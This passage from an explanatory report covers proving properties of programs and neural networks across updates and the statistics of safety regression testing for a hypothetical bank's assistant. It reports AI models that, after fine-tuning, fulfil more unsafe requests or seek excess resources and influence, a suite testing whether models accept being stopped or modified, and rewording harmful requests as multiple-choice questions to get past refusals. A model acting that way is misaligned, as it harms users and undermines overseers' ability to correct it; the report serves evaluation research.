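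Reading the specification instead of the source code saves less work for Safe, because the specification is almost as long (546 lines versus 657). The proof is still useful because it shows that the compiled program matches what people read. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou also show how to use such a specification to prove shorter statements. For a simple digital currency, they proved that the balances always add up to the total supply.

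Agents can also write specifications, but someone has to check that the specifications mean what was intended. Che and colleagues cite a test in which an agent based on GPT-5.2, now an older model, translated 227 graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations, but only 57.7 percent had the intended meaning. Che and colleagues' tool helps reviewers by altering a statement and showing the effect. For example, if a proof still works without an assumption, the assumption was unnecessary.

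People also need to test the trusted base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their model of the computer with three other implementations and found 35 differences. Some were harmless, but the model had wrongly assumed that a disk always handles requests in the order it receives them. Correcting this required a new invariant for the disk driver. A similar error stalled the first proof of Safe, where the model of Ethereum returned no data when a program read 264 bytes or more from memory. The agent noticed this error because it made a true theorem impossible to prove, but an error that made a false theorem provable would not stop the agent.

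### Larger programs and longer histories

Nobody has yet tested these methods on years of changes by many people. The xv6 repairs took place within 102 days, and two researchers directed all the agent sessions, up to eight of which ran at once. Safe went through four source changes, each touching at most 69 lines. The seL4 proof has a much longer history, but people did most of the work on it without agents.

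The programs were also small. Kaashoek and the other developers of xv6 did not design it for verification, which makes the result more impressive, but they kept it simple for teaching. Ethereum limits each program to about 24 kilobytes. Linux, by contrast, has tens of millions of lines, and nobody has written specifications for most of them.

It is also unclear whether repairs become harder as agents add to a proof. To make checking faster, the xv6 agents replaced general proof automation, which tends to survive small edits, with long, detailed arguments for each case. This is practical while agents can repair the arguments with little effort, but people would struggle to take over such a proof. However, agents can also shorten a proof. After finishing the xv6 proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate all of it from Rocq to Lean. This took some supervision, but the new version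 was half as long and Lean checked it about five times as fast.

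## What can be proved about a neural network after its weights change

A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, so a proof about its source code shows little about what the network will do. Researchers have developed methods for proving things about the weights. These work on small networks and narrow properties, and some can reuse an old proof after an update.

### What a network verifier proves

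*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the problem with two sets, one of inputs we care about and one of outputs we want to rule out. A verifier tries to prove that no input in the first set leads to an output in the second. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all the images made from one photo of a stop sign by changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of the full range. The forbidden outputs are those that rank another label above "stop sign". Such a proof covers a huge number of images, but they are all close to one photo, so it doesn't show that the network recognises any other stop sign.

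Each node in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. Many networks then apply a function called *ReLU*, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A verifier works out the range of values each node can take, instead of running the network on one input at a time.

Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two nodes compute p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and the output is p + q. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

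1. Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose.
2. Suppose x ≥ 0. Then q is 0 and p is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.
3. Suppose x < 0. Then p is 0 and q is at most 1, so the output is again at most 1.

The first bound was loose because it allowed p and q to both be 1, which no input can cause. Splitting the problem into cases removed that possibility. Bounding first and splitting where necessary is called *branch and bound*. The number of cases can double with every node we split on, so it can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021).

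Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. We can quickly check whether a given input breaks a property, but no known method quickly finds such an input, or rules one out, for every network. One reason is that people can encode logic puzzles as networks, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle.

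This result is about the worst case, which fine-tuning doesn't make worse. Fine-tuning usually leaves a network with the same number of nodes, whereas programs tend to grow as patches accumulate.

### The sizes that verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017. In that year, Katz and colleagues tested one on ACAS Xu, 45 networks of 300 nodes each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of the proof attempts took days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The time limit was under two minutes per question.

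The same competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties, though some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two small vision transformers, which had at most 76,000 weights and use the same basic design as language models. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The transformer score is low partly because the benchmark left out images that a simple method could already verify.

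Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. However, this benchmark was not designed to catch false proofs, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks. They also penalised the winner once. A verifier can have bugs, so it belongs to the trusted base. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. AI agents can already help write verifiers. Two researchers used Claude Code to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and it received no penalties.

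### An old proof and a new network

Suppose the bank has a tiny fraud detector that computes

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

and flags a payment if the result is above 0. The inputs x₁ and x₂ measure how a payment differs from a known fraud. We want to prove that the detector flags every payment for which both inputs are within 0.1 of 0. The lowest possible result is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the property holds with a margin of 0.2.

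The bank now fine-tunes the detector. This adds 0.5 to each weight and takes 0.1 off the constant, which gives

g(x) = 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.4

We could try to transfer the old proof by bounding how much the update changes the result. The change is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.1, which is at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.2 in absolute value. Subtracting this from the old margin leaves 0, so the old proof no longer guarantees a result above 0.

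We could also prove the property again from the new weights. The lowest possible value of g is 0.4 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.1, so the new detector flags all these payments.

The transfer failed because it added two worst cases that occur at different inputs. The old result is lowest at x₁ = −0.1 and x₂ = 0.1. The update lowers the result most when both inputs are −0.1, but the old result is 0.4 there, which leaves a large margin.

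Transferring a proof takes little computation, because one calculation covers every update up to a given size. But the transfer can fail even when the property still holds, and each transfer reduces the guaranteed margin. If the bank had made the same change in two equal steps, the transferred guarantee would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0. A fresh proof after the second step would restore it to 0.1. A fresh proof takes one line for a single node but may require checking thousands of cases for a large network.

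*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar rule for networks with many layers. The old set of cases still proves a property of a single output if the change to the final layer's weights is at most the old margin divided by the largest possible size of the values entering that layer.

### Reusing the old search

A middle option is to prove the property again but use the old proof to find the new one faster. Ugare and colleagues do this with their tool IVAN. In their small example, the verifier first tried to prove the property for all inputs at once and failed. After four splits, it had five cases it could prove. It had computed nine bounds, including those for the failed attempts.

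For the updated network, IVAN starts with the five final cases and skips the four that were too broad. It can also drop splits that helped little, which leaves three bounds to compute. IVAN computes each bound from the new weights and splits a case further if its bound is too loose. The new proof is therefore as strong as one built from scratch, and a badly chosen case only slows verification.

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduced FANC, which saves ranges of values partway through the network from which the verifier could prove the property. FANC then adapts these ranges to the new network. If the values in a later query fall inside one of them, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *MUC-G4* (2025) instead saves small sets of conditions that cannot all hold, which show why a counterexample was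 impossible, and uses them to guide the new search.

| Tool | Updates tested | Speed-up over starting again |
|---|---|---|
| FANC | Rounding or removing weights | Up to 4.1 times |
| IVAN | Rounding weights to 8 or 16 bits | 2.4 times on average for image classifiers, 3.8 times for ACAS Xu |
| MUC-G4 | Rounding or removing weights | 14.1 times on average for rounding, 9.2 times for removal |

The figures for MUC-G4 are not comparable with the others, because its baseline was a conventional SMT solver rather than a specialised network verifier. IVAN's largest gain was on a question whose time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Its test networks had 300 to 9,508 nodes.

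These updates make a network smaller or faster and are meant to preserve its behaviour, whereas developers fine-tune a network to change its behaviour. Ugare and colleagues also tried random changes to every weight. IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting again when the weights changed by 2 percent, but at 10 percent it was slower on four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. They argue that even the 2 percent change disturbs a network more than practical updates do, but they did not test fine-tuning.

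*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found that carelessly reusing saved ranges can slow verification. Reuse gives modest gains even when the weights stay the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speed-ups of at most 1.9 times for a series of related questions about one network.

### Bounding the difference between two versions

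Another approach, like regression verification of programs, compares the new network with the old one. Tracking the difference between them directly gives a much tighter bound than bounding each network separately and subtracting. The old fraud detector gives results between 0.2 and 0.8, and the new one between 0.1 and 0.7. From these ranges alone, the update could lower a result by as much as 0.7 or raise it by as much as 0.5. But we already know that the change is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.1, which lies between −0.2 and 0.

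*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced this method for networks with many layers. It follows both networks through each layer and keeps a separate bound on the difference between their values. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows the benefit with two identical networks. Tracking the difference shows that it is exactly 0 throughout, while subtracting one network's bounds from the other's leaves a range of possible differences.

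Tracking the difference between two networks helped VeryDiff, the tool in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), prove that their outputs stay close over larger sets of inputs. But tracking slowed VeryDiff down when the tool had to prove that both networks always rank the same label first.

Comparing the old and new networks works well when the weights have only been rounded, because any large difference in output is unwelcome. Fine-tuning is meant to change some outputs, so someone has to specify which differences are allowed.

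### Certificates that survive fine-tuning

Developers can also do the proof before the update. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for a region of weights around the current model in which every model has the desired property. Developers can then fine-tune however they like, as long as they move the final weights back into the region.

Suppose the original fraud detector's two weights and its constant may each move by up to t. In the worst case, the change in the constant lowers the result by t and the change in each weight lowers it by another 0.1t, so the lowest result is 0.2 − 1.2t. With t = 0.15, this is 0.02, so every detector in the region within 0.15 of the original values flags the payments we care about. This certificate holds after any number of fine-tuning runs if the weights and constant end up inside the region, whatever path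 they took.

But the region limits what the model can learn. The bank's update moved each weight by 0.5. To stay inside the region, the bank would have to cut that to 0.15, even though we proved that the full update was safe.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on hate-speech detection, using language models from OpenAI and other companies to turn text into lists of numbers. They left these models unchanged and fine-tuned only the single layer on top that classified the text. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task after the layer had learned a new task, but it sometimes reduced accuracy on the new one.

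This guarantee covers average accuracy, so it doesn't rule out any particular mistake. It is also partly statistical, because the developers measure accuracy on a sample. With 1,000 independent examples, they would have to subtract about 4 percentage points to be 95 percent confident in the bound.

Extending the method to all layers of a language model would be difficult. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explain that their bounds get looser as networks get deeper. In a deep enough network, the certified region may allow almost no change to the early layers.

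*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents a method that lets a company prove it changed a model only within a stated limit, such as a maximum total change or a maximum number of changed weights, without revealing the weights. They tested it on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. An auditor could in principle use such a proof to check that a secret model is still inside a certified region. Without such a region, the limit is little evidence of how the model behaves, because a small change can still remove its safety training. Shang and colleagues state that their proofs don't guarantee that a model is benign.

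### Why language models are harder

After an update, bounds proved for the layers before the first changed one still hold, so developers who fine-tune only the last layer can reuse the bounds for all the earlier ones. But fine-tuning a language model usually changes weights in nearly every layer, which leaves no earlier bounds to reuse.

Developers could redo every proof after each update if the proofs took little enough computation, but even describing the inputs is difficult. Pixel values can vary smoothly within a range, while text consists of separate *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text in the set it is checking. To avoid this, the verifier must be able to analyze the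 model's internals, and the set must follow a rule, such as including all texts that fit a certain template.

Developers could instead build a model whose output can never change much when its input changes slightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would make the model less capable. A small change to the input should sometimes change the output a lot, as when someone adds "not" to an instruction. The guarantees also weaken as models get more layers. If each of ten layers can double a difference, the bound allows it to grow by a factor of 1,024.

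**No formula defines a harmful answer.** A verifier needs an exact set of forbidden outputs. For the stop sign, we could define that set by comparing the scores of the labels. Whether a text is harmful depends on what it means, who reads it and what they already know. The maximum safe dose of a drug is useful to a nurse and may be dangerous to someone in crisis. A list of forbidden words would block the answer the nurse needs and miss a harmful answer phrased in other words.

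We could train a second network, a grader, to score answers for harm and define an answer as harmful if it scores above 0.5. That definition is a formula, and the competition's new file format can express properties that involve several networks. But a proof would show only that the model's answers never score above 0.5. Any harmful answer that the grader wrongly scored at or below 0.5 would satisfy the specification. Fine-tuning might even make such answers more common if it rewarded the model for low scores from the same grader.

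### What can still be proved

Verifiers can prove narrower things about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computed guaranteed bounds on *attention* in early layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Attention determines how much the model draws on each part of a text when it processes another part. The calculation took about a second per sample for the first layer. We can't determine from these bounds what the model will write.

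Another option is to verify a small filter that checks messages before they reach the language model. The competition included two such filters, each with about 4,000 weights. One recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. For each test sentence, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. The verifier had to prove that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662.

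Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box may not match any real sentence. A real paraphrase can also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. However, the proofs remain valid when developers fine-tune the language model behind the filter, as long as they don't change the filter or the step that converts sentences into numbers.

**Compact proofs** use knowledge of how a model works internally. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that find the largest number in a list. Running a model on every possible list would prove its accuracy, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or almost 17 million. If we understand how the model picks out the largest number, we can check that mechanism instead and derive a minimum accuracy with much less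 computation. They found that a better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the proof as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how they work, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. This might also help with updates, since we could run the same program on the new weights after fine-tuning. The new bound will be correct either way, but it should stay high if the explanation still fits the weights and will fall if it doesn't. The paper also cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

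The main obstacle is that no explanation of a model is complete. Each part of the model has small deviations that follow no known pattern, and a proof has to assume the worst case for all of them at once. The same problem made the transferred proof of the fraud detector too weak, but here it occurs across the whole model. Gross and colleagues, who studied one-layer models on a toy task, identify these accumulating errors as a key obstacle.

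**Proofs about the surrounding software** avoid most of these difficulties. The bank can define a harmful action, such as paying out more than 500 in a day without an employee's approval, even though it can't define a harmful answer. If the language model can move money only by calling `withdraw`, a programmer can put the limit in `withdraw` and prove that no sequence of calls exceeds it. This proof, like the one that the balance never falls below 0, still holds after any fine-tuning of the model.

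Such a proof depends on the model having no other way to move money, and on the employee noticing a bad request. It also doesn't cover harm done by the text itself. If a customer asks the bank's assistant whether an investment is safe and gets a false answer, there is no call for the software to block.

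## What one passed regression suite establishes

Nobody can prove that the bank's assistant will never help a fraudster or mislead a customer about an investment, so the bank has to test every new version.

### How a safety suite works

Suppose the bank wants to check that its assistant doesn't help people commit fraud. This takes four steps.

1. Testers write prompts that ask for such help, for example with a convincing fake invoice. They can also build simulated tasks. In one, they connect the assistant to a copy of the account system, pose as the account holder and ask for a transfer.
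2. They run each test one or more times and store the answers. The answers depend on settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable next token.
3. A grader marks each answer. A simple rule can check whether the assistant made the transfer, but judging text usually takes a person or another language model.
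4. The bank compares the results with a threshold it chose in advance, such as at most 1 percent failures, and with the previous version's results.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a pass. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 30 questions about whether a model would accept being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. A model passes only if it accepts without conditions, so a hedged answer counts as a failure.

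### A suite with no failures

Suppose the assistant passes 1,000 tests out of 1,000. It may still fail occasionally. If it fails a fraction p of the time, the probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result by setting this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 1,000, this gives p ≈ 0.003, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. A model that failed more often would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. In general, p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

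1,000 clean tests are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower that limit to one failure in a million, the bank would need about three million clean tests. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise the limit to about 0.47 percent.

The same calculation applies to repeated runs of one prompt. If the assistant gives a harmful answer to a prompt one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90 percent of the time. The bank would have to run the prompt 29 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

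*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to 0 to keep results from varying. Suppose the assistant gets a yes-or-no question wrong 40 percent of the time at its normal temperature. At temperature 0 it would always pick the more probable answer, which is the right one, so the test would miss a mistake that customers often see.

Repeated runs also can't replace new prompts. The *New Report* on evaluation statistics (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test set's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same prompts a thousand times measures accuracy on those prompts very precisely, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from choosing those prompts over others.

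**The 3/n rule assumes that testers draw the tests at random from real use.** Safety suites rarely meet this condition, because testers usually write harmful requests on purpose and few bank customers make them. If one message in 1,000 is a harmful request and the assistant handles all the others safely, a failure rate of 0.3 percent on harmful requests means 3 failures in a million messages, instead of the 3,000 there would be if that rate applied to every message. But fraudsters also try wordings that the testers didn't think of, and the assistant may fail on those much more often.

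The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the bank's 1,000 tests consist of 100 situations in ten wordings each, and the assistant always treats the ten wordings alike. Then the 1,000 tests count as only 100, and the upper limit is 3 percent. Miller measured this effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The true uncertainty in the score was about three times the estimate from a calculation that treated every question as independent.

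### Comparing two versions

Now suppose the bank fine-tunes the assistant, and its failure rate rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. We want to know how many prompts the bank needs to notice. It usually accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real change, which statisticians call 80 percent *power*. If it tests each version on its own set of n prompts, the number it needs is approximately

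n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and 7.85 comes from the two accepted risks. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, this is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per version. To detect a rise from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, the bank would need about 163,000.

Many suites are far smaller than this. One of Kaplan's had 35 harmful requests, and he calculated that it could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. A model could therefore become much less safe without such a suite showing a significant change. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change could have gone undetected.

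He also ran his tests twice on each of 40 combinations of model and settings to see how much the score varies when nothing has changed. On a suite of 180 prompts, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

The bank can learn more from a given number of prompts, say 1,000, by running both versions on each prompt and comparing the two results.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
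|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 968 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 16 |

The old version failed 20 tests and the new one failed 28. If we treat these as results from two unrelated sets of prompts, a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.24, which means that two equally safe versions would differ by at least this much about 24 percent of the time.

A paired test uses only the 16 prompts whose results changed, leaving out the 984 on which the versions agree. Twelve changed from pass to fail and four from fail to pass. If the update made the model neither more nor less safe, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of 12 or more of the 16 going from pass to fail would be 2,517/65,536, or about 0.04. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.08.

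This is still above the usual cut-off of 0.05, though a split of 13 to 3 would have given 0.02. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for both versions. The 16 prompts that both versions failed add noise to the unpaired comparison but are no evidence of which version is safer.

A p-value of 0.08 doesn't show that the versions are equally safe. The bank should read the 12 new failures whatever the p-value is. If one of them reveals a customer's account number, the bank has to fix that failure even if the average has improved.

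Testing many categories of harm separately causes the opposite problem, false alarms. With 40 categories and a 5 percent risk in each, the bank should expect two false alarms when nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when it makes many comparisons.

### Flips behind a steady average

If 12 prompts had changed from pass to fail and another 12 from fail to pass, the failure rate would have stayed the same, but the bank would have had 12 new failures. Offsetting changes like these often occur when developers update models.

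Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the *negative flip rate* as the share of tests passed by the old version that the new version fails. In the table above, it is 12 out of 980, or 1.2 percent. They studied six updates of small public models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems counted, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those. In another test, an old version gave the expected answer that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey.

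Sheng and Lu used one answer per question, so some of these flips may be close calls that could have gone either way. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) reduced this problem by asking each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the newer model was reliably better on 11.0 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. His definition of "reliably" includes changes of two correct answers in ten, which chance can easily produce, but the median change among the questions that met it was five in ten.

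Cacioli also found that a single run at temperature 0 missed 42 percent of the questions that had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the changes it showed were not reliable.

A small update can still cause many flips. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in text classifiers after even the slightest changes to training, and *MUSCLE* (2024) found more when the new model's average gain was smaller. All these studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were safe, so we can't use them to estimate how often safety tests flip. They still give the bank a good reason to look at individual results as well as the average.

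### How much safety scores vary after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on safety scores. The researchers fine-tuned two small public models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers that contained nothing about safety. Each training run made five passes through the data, and they saved a version after each pass. They repeated every run five times with the same data and settings but a different *random seed*, a number that determines the random choices made during training. Together with a further experiment described below, these runs produced 150 versions.

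They tested these versions with SORRY-Bench, a suite of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, such as financial crime, hate speech and medical advice. The score is the share of requests the model fulfils, so a higher score is worse. The grader was a language model that other researchers had trained on 2,640 answers labelled by people.

Fine-tuning made the model fulfil substantially more unsafe requests in every combination of model and data, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through one dataset scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that gap may come from randomness in the answers, since these tests used a temperature of 0.7. But the scores also differed between seeds at temperature 0, which removes that randomness.

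Fraser and colleagues then ran the suite five times on the same version at a temperature of 0.7. The scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, enough that a single run could change a researcher's conclusion. When they asked one model to insult Asian students, in one run it criticised the user for asking and in another it wrote xenophobic abuse.

Randomness in the answers is measurement error, which the bank can reduce by running the suite more times. A difference between seeds, however, is a real difference between two models. The bank has to test the exact version it will release, because a pass doesn't carry over to another run of the same training recipe. A researcher who wants to know whether a dataset makes models less safe has to train several models on it, since a single pair of runs might differ by chance.

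Their other results show how much the choice of experiment matters:

- Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models fulfil more unsafe requests on average, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped. It had no clear effect on Mistral.
- When they fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, its safety declined much less. This suggests that the new content did most of the damage, and not the process of fine-tuning itself.
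- A fulfilled request isn't always harmful. Asked for insults to use at a family dinner, one model produced a mild remark about the economy and another a list of crude abuse. The grader counted both as failures.
- GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service, probably because the company adds safeguards there.

These results come from one English-language suite, run mostly on small models. Larger models may be more consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same questions several times, while models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose often did. The bank's assistant may be more like the fine-tuned models.

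### When the grader is wrong

So far we have assumed that the grader recognises every failure. Suppose it catches only 80 percent of harmful answers. If it flags nothing in 1,000 tests, the limit of 0.3 percent applies only to answers it would flag, so the limit on harmful answers is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.4 percent.

Graders also flag some safe answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a formula that covers both kinds of error. If the grader flags a share t of harmful answers and a share f of safe ones, and the model's true failure rate is r, then

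share flagged = f + (t − f) × r

Suppose t is 90 percent, f is 2 percent, and the bank will accept a failure rate of up to 1 percent. A model at that limit would have 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01, or 2.88 percent, of its answers flagged. Even a model that never fails would have 2 percent flagged.

To use the formula, the bank must estimate t and f by having people label a sample of answers. If the sample contains 20 harmful answers and the grader catches 16, the estimate of t is 80 percent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Feng and colleagues therefore certify a model only if the share flagged is far enough below the limit to allow for this uncertainty.

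Kaplan argues that a grader's errors largely cancel out when we compare two versions, if the errors are the same for both. The formula supports this. If t and f stay the same after the update, subtracting one version's flagged share from the other's cancels the standalone f term and leaves the true difference multiplied by t − f, which is 0.88 here. But fine-tuning can change t and f.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on several tasks, including answering multiple-choice science questions with a single letter. They then gave the models 1,840 safety questions. Some models had learned the format so thoroughly that they answered these with a single letter too. The grader, Llama Guard, marked many of these answers as unsafe, even though a reply of "C" gives no help to someone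 asking how to commit a crime. For one model, the share of answers marked harmful rose from 7 percent before fine-tuning to 36 percent afterwards.

If a grader instead marked single letters as safe, the model would pass the suite without having refused anything. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite other work showing that rewriting a harmful request as a multiple-choice question may lead a model to answer it when it would normally refuse. They recommend measuring whether answers are coherent as well as safe, and suggest writing safety tests in the format the model will use.

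Even when a model's answers are coherent, the choice of suite and grader can reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than its baseline on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. When a smaller Llama model was trained on general instructions, Llama Guard's measure of harm improved while SORRY-Bench's measure of compliance got worse.

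The bank can't solve this by adding prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark, marked by three graders. Differences in how strict the graders were overall accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the average score, and this part stays the same however many prompts there are. Averaging over three graders and three wordings of the grading instructions roughly halved the error. That makes the score more stable, but the average still won't reflect a kind of harm that all three graders miss.

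Other studies found further weaknesses:

- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that graders can change their verdicts between identical runs even at temperature 0. The share of affected items ranged from 0.13 percent for one grader to between 5 and 10 percent for another.
- Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 graders and found that they seldom adapted when the definition of safety departed from their own. If the bank decides that its assistant must never recommend an investment, a grader may keep passing answers that do.
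- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared graders with thousands of human labels and found that their accuracy could fall close to chance on answers unlike those used to validate them.

The bank should therefore have people label a new sample of answers after each update, including some that the grader passed.

### The claim a pass supports

A pass also depends on the model's settings. Kaplan took a model that can reason step by step before answering and fine-tuned it on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. He then tested whether it would turn down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required. It did about as well as a model trained only on correct advice when reasoning was switched on, but it passed 30 percentage points less often when reasoning was switched off. Companies sometimes switch reasoning off to save money, and a suite run with reasoning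 on would have missed the problem.

Suppose the bank's new version passes 1,000 tests drawn independently at random from a large collection of fraud requests, and people have confirmed that the grader catches at least 80 percent of this version's harmful answers. The bank can then claim, with 95 percent confidence, that this version gives harmful answers to fewer than about 0.4 percent of requests like those in the collection, at the settings it tested. This assumes that the bank hasn't used these tests to choose or train the version, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as with customers. The claim doesn't cover other kinds of harm or the version produced by the next fine-tuning run.

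## How errors build up over many updates

The bank will probably fine-tune its assistant many times, and each test can give a wrong answer. An error rate that is acceptable for one update may be too high over twenty.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose the bank tests each new version with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The chance that 20 harmless updates all pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 percent.

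Misses are worse, because nobody knows about them. If one update in 20 makes the assistant seriously less safe, and the suite misses a fifth of these, each update has a 1 percent chance of causing an unnoticed regression. The chance of at least one is 18 percent over 20 updates (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 63 percent over 100.

These calculations assume that the errors are independent. Without that assumption, we can still add up each update's chance of error to get an upper limit on the chance of at least one error. For 20 updates, that limit is 20 percent.

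The bank could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of harm. If it accepts a 0.25 percent risk of a false alarm on each update, the total risk over 20 updates stays below 5 percent. But with 2,300 prompts per version, the suite's chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent would then fall from 80 percent to about 41 percent. The bank would need about 4,400 prompts per version to bring it back to 80 percent.

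Keeping the 5 percent threshold and retesting on new prompts takes less testing, because the second test is needed only after an alarm. A harmless update fails both tests only 0.25 percent of the time, while the harmful one fails both 64 percent of the time.

### Drift and the choice of baseline

No finite test can prove that a new version is exactly as safe as the old one, so developers usually allow a small drop. Suppose the assistant refuses 99 percent of fraud requests, and the bank accepts any version that is at most half a percentage point worse than the previous one. If every update lowers the refusal rate by the full half point, the rate falls to 98.5 percent after one update and 89 percent after 20. The assistant then helps with 11 percent of fraud requests instead of 1 percent, even though every version passed. This can happen even if the bank measures each rate perfectly.

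The remedy is to keep an early version as a fixed baseline and compare each new version with it as well as with the previous one. The accumulated drop is much easier to detect than a single step. The bank needs about 7,700 prompts per version to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the first half-point drop, but fewer than 100 to have the same chance of noticing the full ten-point drop. With 1,000 prompts, it would probably notice the drift by the fourth update.

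Medical researchers call this kind of drift *bio-creep*. It can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They measured how many sick patients the software recognised and how many healthy ones it cleared. A new version had to be better on one measure and at most 5 points worse on the other.

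In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the share of healthy patients that the final approved version cleared. The results for sick patients were similar.

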